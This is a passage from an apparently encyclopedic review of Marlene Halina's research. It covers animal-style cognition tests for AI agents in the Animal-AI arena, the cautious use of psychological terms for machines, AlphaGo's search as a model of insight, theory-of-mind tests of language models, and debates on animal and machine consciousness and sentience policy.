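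Voudouris and colleagues also compared each agent's odds of passing (passes divided by failures) with those of an agent that moved at random. The children's odds were 47 times as high, compared with about 22 times for each of the competition's top two agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, and 6.5 times for Dreamer-v3. In 2019, Beyret and colleagues had expected the tests to remain a challenge for years, and the tests did remain difficult for agents of this kind.

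*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), a study without Halina, tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks the children had played. Each model received an image and replied with written commands to turn or move by a given amount. The models managed some of the easiest tasks, but they did worse than the children on every level and never outperformed the competition's ten best agents. Showing them a worked example made no notable difference.

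This October 2024 study seems to be the latest test of language models in the arena. The models it tested are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Researchers are still testing object permanence elsewhere. In September 2026, *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) introduced a benchmark and training material for AI models that generate video.

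### What passing an animal test shows

An agent can pass a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues found signs of this in the competition's agents. The agents did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls and floor were unusual colours, which should make no difference to an agent that knows how to reach food. They had probably learned to rely on cues that happened to work in training.

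The 2025 results give a second reason for caution. The researchers wrote a rule-based agent that heads for visible food and changes direction when it gets stuck. Without any learning, this agent would have come 27th in the competition, two places below Dreamer-v3. An overall score therefore can't show whether an agent is reasoning about its surroundings. Results on individual levels are more informative, especially where the food is out of sight.

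An agent's test score depends on its training as well as its learning algorithm, as Beyret and colleagues had warned. Trrrrr won the competition with a customised version of an algorithm called PPO, trained for 70 million steps on a programme its developers had designed. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained standard PPO on their own programme of tasks, and the resulting agent would have come 61st, one place below the agent that moved at random. Comparative psychologists face the same problem when an animal's history might explain its success.

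One remedy is to use many different tests, which is also how Halina defends the evidence for mindreading in apes. If an agent finds hidden food behind walls, in the dark and in rooms of unfamiliar colours, one accidental cue is less likely to explain its success. This can show that a machine reliably does what an animal does, but it doesn't settle whether the machine does so in the same way. Psychologists still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects. Halina's advice to study animals' errors applies here too.

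Failures are also hard to interpret. The language models received one image after each set of commands, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food to its side. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task, and they often steered slightly past the food. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that controlling the agent may sometimes have been harder than solving the problem, so some failures may not be evidence of what the models understood. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both overstating and understating how similar AI systems are to humans and other animals.

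Even a machine that works differently from an animal can be a useful model of one. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (2024), Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers on animal minds should use such models far more. Fewer than a quarter of the researchers in their survey reported using computational models. Voudouris's team points to a 2022 study by Manuel Baum and colleagues in which Goffin's cockatoos learned to open a puzzle box by removing a disc and then a bar. Baum's team fed the birds' actions into several learning algorithms and checked which ones learned most like the birds.

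A critic could object that the model leaves out most of what the bird had to do, because it treats removing the disc as a single yes-or-no step when it takes careful work with beak and claws. The Animal-AI arena keeps more of the problem, since an agent has to find the food and steer towards it, but it still simplifies a great deal. A raven that pulls up food on a string has to hold each loop with its foot while it reaches for the next. In the arena's version, the agent is a ball that has to drag food out of a red zone with a U-shaped block.

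## Psychological terms and consciousness in AI

In 2019, when psychological language was becoming common in AI research, Halina and Shevlin gave advice on choosing between psychological terms and plain descriptions of behaviour. Developers face this choice when, for example, an AI agent finds hidden food in the Animal-AI arena. They can report that it went round the wall or that it "understands" where the food is.

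### Rich psychological terms

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, accept much of the psychological language used in AI. "Memory" and "reinforcement" have separate histories in psychology and computer science, and people rarely confuse the two senses. "Learning" and "behavior" are broad enough to cover machines. They urge care with rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", because cognitive scientists still disagree about when these apply even to animals. The boundary between rich terms and the others isn't sharp. Even "memory" becomes contentious when the question is whether a jay remembers hiding its food, and researchers now call the jay's ability "episodic-like" memory to avoid claiming that the bird relives the event.

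Their main example is ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018. It learned to predict what simple agents would do next by observing them move around a grid. It also passed a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject expects someone with a mistaken belief to act on it. Shevlin and Halina praise the work because its developers drew heavily on cognitive science, but they say psychologists would describe ToMnet as reading behaviour, not minds. Its success would therefore show that behaviour-reading alone can pass a traditional test. Psychologists had suspected this but couldn't demonstrate it with animals, because they never know an animal's full learning history.

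That result supports sceptics about ape mindreading, at least where the evidence is a single test. It is also in tension with Halina's 2015 paper, in which a mindreader needs only an internal variable that reliably varies with another's mental state. ToMnet might have such a variable, and Shevlin and Halina give no argument that it doesn't.

Shevlin and Halina expect careless use of rich psychological terms to make machines and animals harder to compare, since AI researchers often report "understanding" or "creativity" without the tests a psychologist would demand. They also see ethical and legal risks, because many rich terms are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. Readers told that an agent is "intrinsically motivated" may infer that it has desires or even moral responsibility, and they may not realise that a program with "imagination"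 only tries out actions in a model of its environment. Shevlin and Halina fear that such misunderstandings will lead to moral panics, bad laws and a loss of funding when machines disappoint people.

Familiar words such as "perception" can also obscure what is new about a machine. The image-recognition systems of 2019 needed far more examples than a person does, and slight changes to a picture could make them misidentify it completely, yet they outperformed people at some medical imaging tasks. Shevlin and Halina suggest coining new terms, as psychologists did with "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning". They advise AI researchers, until such terms exist, to learn the standards of evidence that psychologists apply to a rich term before using it. Researchers need these standards even when they can see a program's code, because neural networks are hard to interpret and psychologists have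 no agreed mechanism for theory of mind, even in adult humans, to compare the code with.

Their predictions have had mixed success. Funding did not dry up, and although many people now attribute minds to machines, this is mostly not because of the wording of research papers. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Shevlin largely blames companies that design chatbots to seem human. Wording is still a problem, though. The blogger pauldfr, in *What does it mean to have a mind?*, discusses research in which Anthropic's model Claude "represented" stress when it found it was short of resources for a task. The researchers said this didn't show that Claude was conscious, so readers have to work out what "stress" means there.

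### Banning the terms, or using them freely

Some researchers oppose applying psychological terms to machines at all. According to *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. The linguist Emily Bender (2024) objects on moral grounds. People who call the computer a brain usually also call the brain a computer, and Bender thinks this makes machines seem more than they are and worsens our understanding of people.

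This side's best argument concerns language models. Developers train them on text in which people constantly describe their beliefs and feelings, so a model would produce such descriptions whether or not it had beliefs or feelings. The descriptions are therefore poor evidence of a mind. Engineers can also describe what the model does as predicting the next word, and if that explains the output, attributing beliefs to the model adds nothing to the explanation.

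The last step is weak because a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that the person has no beliefs. A mechanistic explanation and an intentional one can both be true of the same act. Shevlin makes this reply, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, also criticises attempts to debunk machine minds. Halina's reply to Povinelli had the same form, since an argument implying that no one has a mental ability can't show that apes in particular lack it. The point about training text still holds, however, so researchers need evidence other than a model's statements about itself.

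The view at the other extreme is that anyone may use a psychological term wherever it predicts behaviour. Daniel Dennett gave the classic defence in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards a system, you assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, a player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, although nobody can predict its next move by tracing currents through its circuits. Dennett holds that a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

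People also treat one another this way, saying what a friend believes without inspecting the friend's brain. The computer scientist John McCarthy went further in 1979 and wrote that even thermostats have beliefs, a passage that *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* discusses. He added that machine beliefs belong to a simpler setting than human ones and that researchers should ascribe mental qualities one at a time.

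ToMnet shows why Halina would want more than this. Two systems can behave alike on familiar tests and differ on new ones, so success on a few tests may support the wrong attribution. A follower of Dennett could answer that the intentional stance would then fail on the new tests, and that researchers should withdraw the attribution. The two positions are therefore fairly close on words like "belief", because both require varied tests. They differ more over "awareness" or "agency", because people who hear those words draw conclusions about moral status, and predicting behaviour doesn't support those conclusions.

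Shevlin now similarly distinguishes "shallow" concepts, such as belief and desire, which depend little on a system's inner workings, from "deep" ones, which depend on them a good deal. He suggests that language models may qualify as minimal cognitive agents with limited, graded states resembling beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine language models' internal workings as well as their behaviour, and argue that the models meet key conditions from philosophical theories of representation. In 2019 Shevlin and Halina wrote that few people in AI would literally attribute beliefs to machines, but philosophers now defend the idea in detail.

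### Insight in AlphaGo

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asks whether DeepMind's AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards of comparative psychology. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that professionals called creative. Halina uses "creativity" and "insight" interchangeably.

Psychologists define insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". In a 1995 study by Bernd Heinrich, a raven pulled up food hanging from a long string on its first trial, making about thirty movements without a mistake after a few pecks. Researchers who credit the bird with insight usually have two abilities in mind. One is mental scenario building, which means running through actions in one's head before trying them. The other is domain-general understanding, or knowledge of how things work that isn't tied to one use. In a classic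 test, people have to fix a lit candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks. They can solve it by tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, which requires seeing the box as something other than a container.

AlphaGo can't check every continuation, because a typical Go position allows about 250 moves and the game has about 10^170 legal positions. Two neural networks narrow the search. DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from expert games, until it predicted the expert's move 56% of the time, and then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game tended to memorise that game's result.

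The program then plays out imaginary games, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in the part of the tree it has already built, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1. A favourite move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.5 and nine visits scores 0.55. A less obvious one with Q = 0.48, P = 0.2 and one visit scores 0.58, so the program explores the less obvious move next.

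When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position. The value network rates the position, and a faster, cruder policy plays the game to its end. The program combines the two results and uses them to update every move on the path. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most rather than the one with the highest average result, because a few unusual results can distort an average. If the most-visited move doesn't have a high average, AlphaGo searches for longer.

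Halina argues that AlphaGo engages in mental scenario building. It can consider a move without playing it, reject the move because of how an imagined game turned out, and find good moves that its training would not have led it to choose. Dennett calls animals that test ideas in their heads this way "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper.

AlphaGo lacks domain-general understanding. Its only input is a 19 × 19 grid with 48 features for each point. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners earns extra points. A human player can usually adapt to that rule, but AlphaGo can't. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go, but it had to train separately for each game and transferred nothing it learned from one game to another.

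One could object that tree search is trial and error carried out inside the machine. Halina can reply that the definition excludes trial and error in the world, and that planning is useful because it avoids this. But the search does not fit the "sudden" part of the definition, since AlphaGo's preference for a move builds up visit by visit. Another objection is that engineers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, while a raven has to find out how string behaves. AlphaGo does differ from the raven in this way, but machines in general need not, because programs such as Dreamer-v3 learn the model they plan with.

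Halina makes clear that the animal evidence is also uncertain. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, became famous in 2002 for bending a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. But she sometimes bent a tool and then used the wrong end, and biologists later found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild. If apparent insight in animals often has a simpler explanation, then fewer animals meet the standard that AlphaGo falls short of.

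Halina still credits AlphaGo with a kind of creativity that many people thought machines could not achieve. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls this kind "transformational" because it changes the space of ideas people use to think about a problem. Go players learn the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo won while playing repeatedly on the second line. Halina suggests that such proverbs help people learn but also keep them from seeing good moves. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo 100–0, which fits this suggestion, though DeepMind had also changed its design. A critic could say that AlphaGo changed how Go players think but never left the rules it was given, and that the telescope also transformed astronomy without being considered creative. But AlphaGo found the moves itself, which puts it somewhere between a telescope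 and a player who sets out to rethink the game.

### *The Limits of Machine Intelligence* as history

Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, including Halina, wrote in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) that AI systems did not come close to animals at transferring what they learn from one task to another, retaining it over time or correcting their own errors. They said that programs that did well on language tests mostly used techniques that didn't generalise to other problems, and they described learning from a handful of examples as a daunting challenge.

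Much of this is out of date now that a single language model can translate, summarise and write code, and a user can often teach it a new task with a few examples in a message. The problem of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses the ability to do an old task when it learns a new one, is more complicated. Developers of language models have largely worked around it by training one model on a huge mixture of material, which is different from learning one thing after another as an animal does.

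Other parts of the paper have held up better. Shevlin and colleagues saw no reason in principle why machines could not reach general intelligence, and they allowed that "bigger networks with more compute" might be enough. They expected the following decade to show whether AI needed major new ideas. Progress since then has favoured scale over new ideas more than the paper's tone suggested, although Shevlin still calls it contentious whether language models lead to general intelligence.

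### Theory of mind in language models

Theory of mind, Halina's best-known subject, has also become a question about language models. Halina gave a talk called "Measuring Theory of Mind in LLMs" in Luxembourg, Beijing and Turin in the summer of 2025, according to Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. The department lists no abstracts, and the title doesn't show what Halina concluded.

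Published results on theory of mind in language models are mixed. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* used newly written questions about nested mental states, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six levels of nesting. But a model may answer such questions correctly by using patterns in the wording that a person would never notice. Soubki and Rambow's *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* surveyed 16 studies and found that fewer than half had checked for this. None of those that had checked found that models did better than people.

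Changing the details of a test is one way to check. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel and colleagues (2026) altered false-belief tasks, and the performance of every model they tested dropped steeply. Asking the models to reason step by step helped overall but made some kinds of altered task harder. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report that models trained to reason cope better with such changes. Some of the negative results may therefore reflect the use of older models. These may include the results in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), which come from a 2024 model.

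These researchers face the problem that Halina described in research on apes, because a model's training data probably included the classic false-belief stories. Varied tests help too, but even a model that passed them all might not produce its answers the way people do. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them, and recommends more work on the computation. That work is easier with a network than with a chimpanzee, because researchers can search the network directly for a variable that tracks what another agent believes.

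*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* argues that most tests measure whether a model can predict what someone will do, not whether it adapts to a new partner. In people the two abilities tend to go together, so psychologists seldom need to test them separately, but the same may not be true of machines.

### Markers of consciousness

A system could track other minds without feeling anything. Consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, is harder to test for, because scientists who study people rely heavily on spoken reports and activity in the cortex, and insects and octopuses can't speak and have no cortex.

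Ginsburg and Jablonka's answer is a transition marker. In a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, Jablonka defines this as a capacity whose presence is evidence that a major evolutionary transition is complete. Their marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning, which Halina also uses to explain success on causal reasoning tests. They start from features many theorists link to consciousness, including selective attention, the binding of separate features into one object, and a system for valuing things as good or bad. They argue that an animal needs all of these to learn in this open-ended way. Researchers could therefore look for consciousness by testing an animal's learning, without first settling which brain mechanism makes it conscious.

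In *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* (2022), Halina, Harrison and Klein object that the marker, unlimited associative learning, is plausible only if its supporters commit to a mechanism. Without one, they argue, the marker cannot settle important borderline cases. If an animal were capable of such learning about smells but not sights, for example, researchers would need a theory of what produces consciousness to judge whether that was enough. They would also need one to distinguish a cluster of features that belong together from a "clutter" of features that merely occur together. Gottlieb later reached a similar conclusion in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, arguing that this kind of learning counts as evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories.

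No theory of consciousness has won general agreement, so a supporter of the marker can object that if every test depends on a theory, scientists who disagree about the theory will also disagree about whether the bee is conscious. This is a serious drawback, but leaving the theory unstated doesn't remove the disagreement.

### Values in sentience policy

Governments have to decide how to treat crabs and octopuses before scientists settle these disputes. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that experts assess whether there is enough evidence to treat an animal or a machine as possibly sentient, and that members of the public then deliberate about which precautions would be proportionate.

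Wandrey and Halina (2025), in *Sentience and society*, see many virtues in this framework but think it takes too little account of values within the science itself. Values can enter before the public is involved, such as when experts decide how much evidence of sentience is enough. If experts wrongly rule out sentience, animals may suffer without protection, but if they wrongly accept it, farmers or researchers may be burdened needlessly. An expert who chooses a threshold has already taken a view on which mistake is worse. Wandrey and Halina therefore discuss ways to evaluate and manage such values democratically.

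The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins would keep the science of sentience separate from the politics of animal welfare, because the two use different standards of evidence. Birch (2022), in *Sentience and the science-policy interface*, replies that scientific evidence is never certain but can still improve decisions. The interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter* gives the example of some surgeons in the 1980s who still operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, a practice that changed after scientists looked at the evidence and the public protested. A drawback of Wandrey and Halina's proposal is that people may more easily dismiss expert findings they dislike once the experts have said that values helped to shape them.

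### Could AI be conscious?

Halina's 2025 article on artificial consciousness for *Selwyn Magazine* is mostly about animals. Halina describes an emerging consensus that consciousness appeared in the Cambrian period, around 540 to 485 million years ago. One proposed origin is movement. An animal that moves has to tell whether leaves rustled because it brushed past them or because a predator is near. Its motor system therefore sends its sensory system signals about the expected effects of its own movements, and this may have been the beginning of a sense of self. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that a structure in the vertebrate midbrain models the body within its surroundings, and that such a model is enough for experience. Insects have a structure with a similar function.

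The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also thinks that consciousness evolved early. Halina presents his argument that complex machines don't have a good claim to consciousness even if relatively simple animals are conscious. AI can reproduce coarse-grained functions such as solving problems, but Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends on the fine-grained functions of metabolism, in which tiny molecules in water attract, repel and diffuse at random. Silicon chips don't do this, whatever program they run. Seth explores a related position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

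An opponent could draw on Merker's account to object that if modelling a body in its surroundings is enough for experience, it isn't obvious why the model has to run on wet molecules. Godfrey-Smith needs a reason to think that the chemistry contributes to experience itself and isn't just how animals happen to do the modelling. The argument also covers only machines built like present computers, so it doesn't settle the case of biobots, which are robots made partly or wholly from living cells. Halina spoke at the London School of Economics in June 2025 about whether biobots could be sentient.
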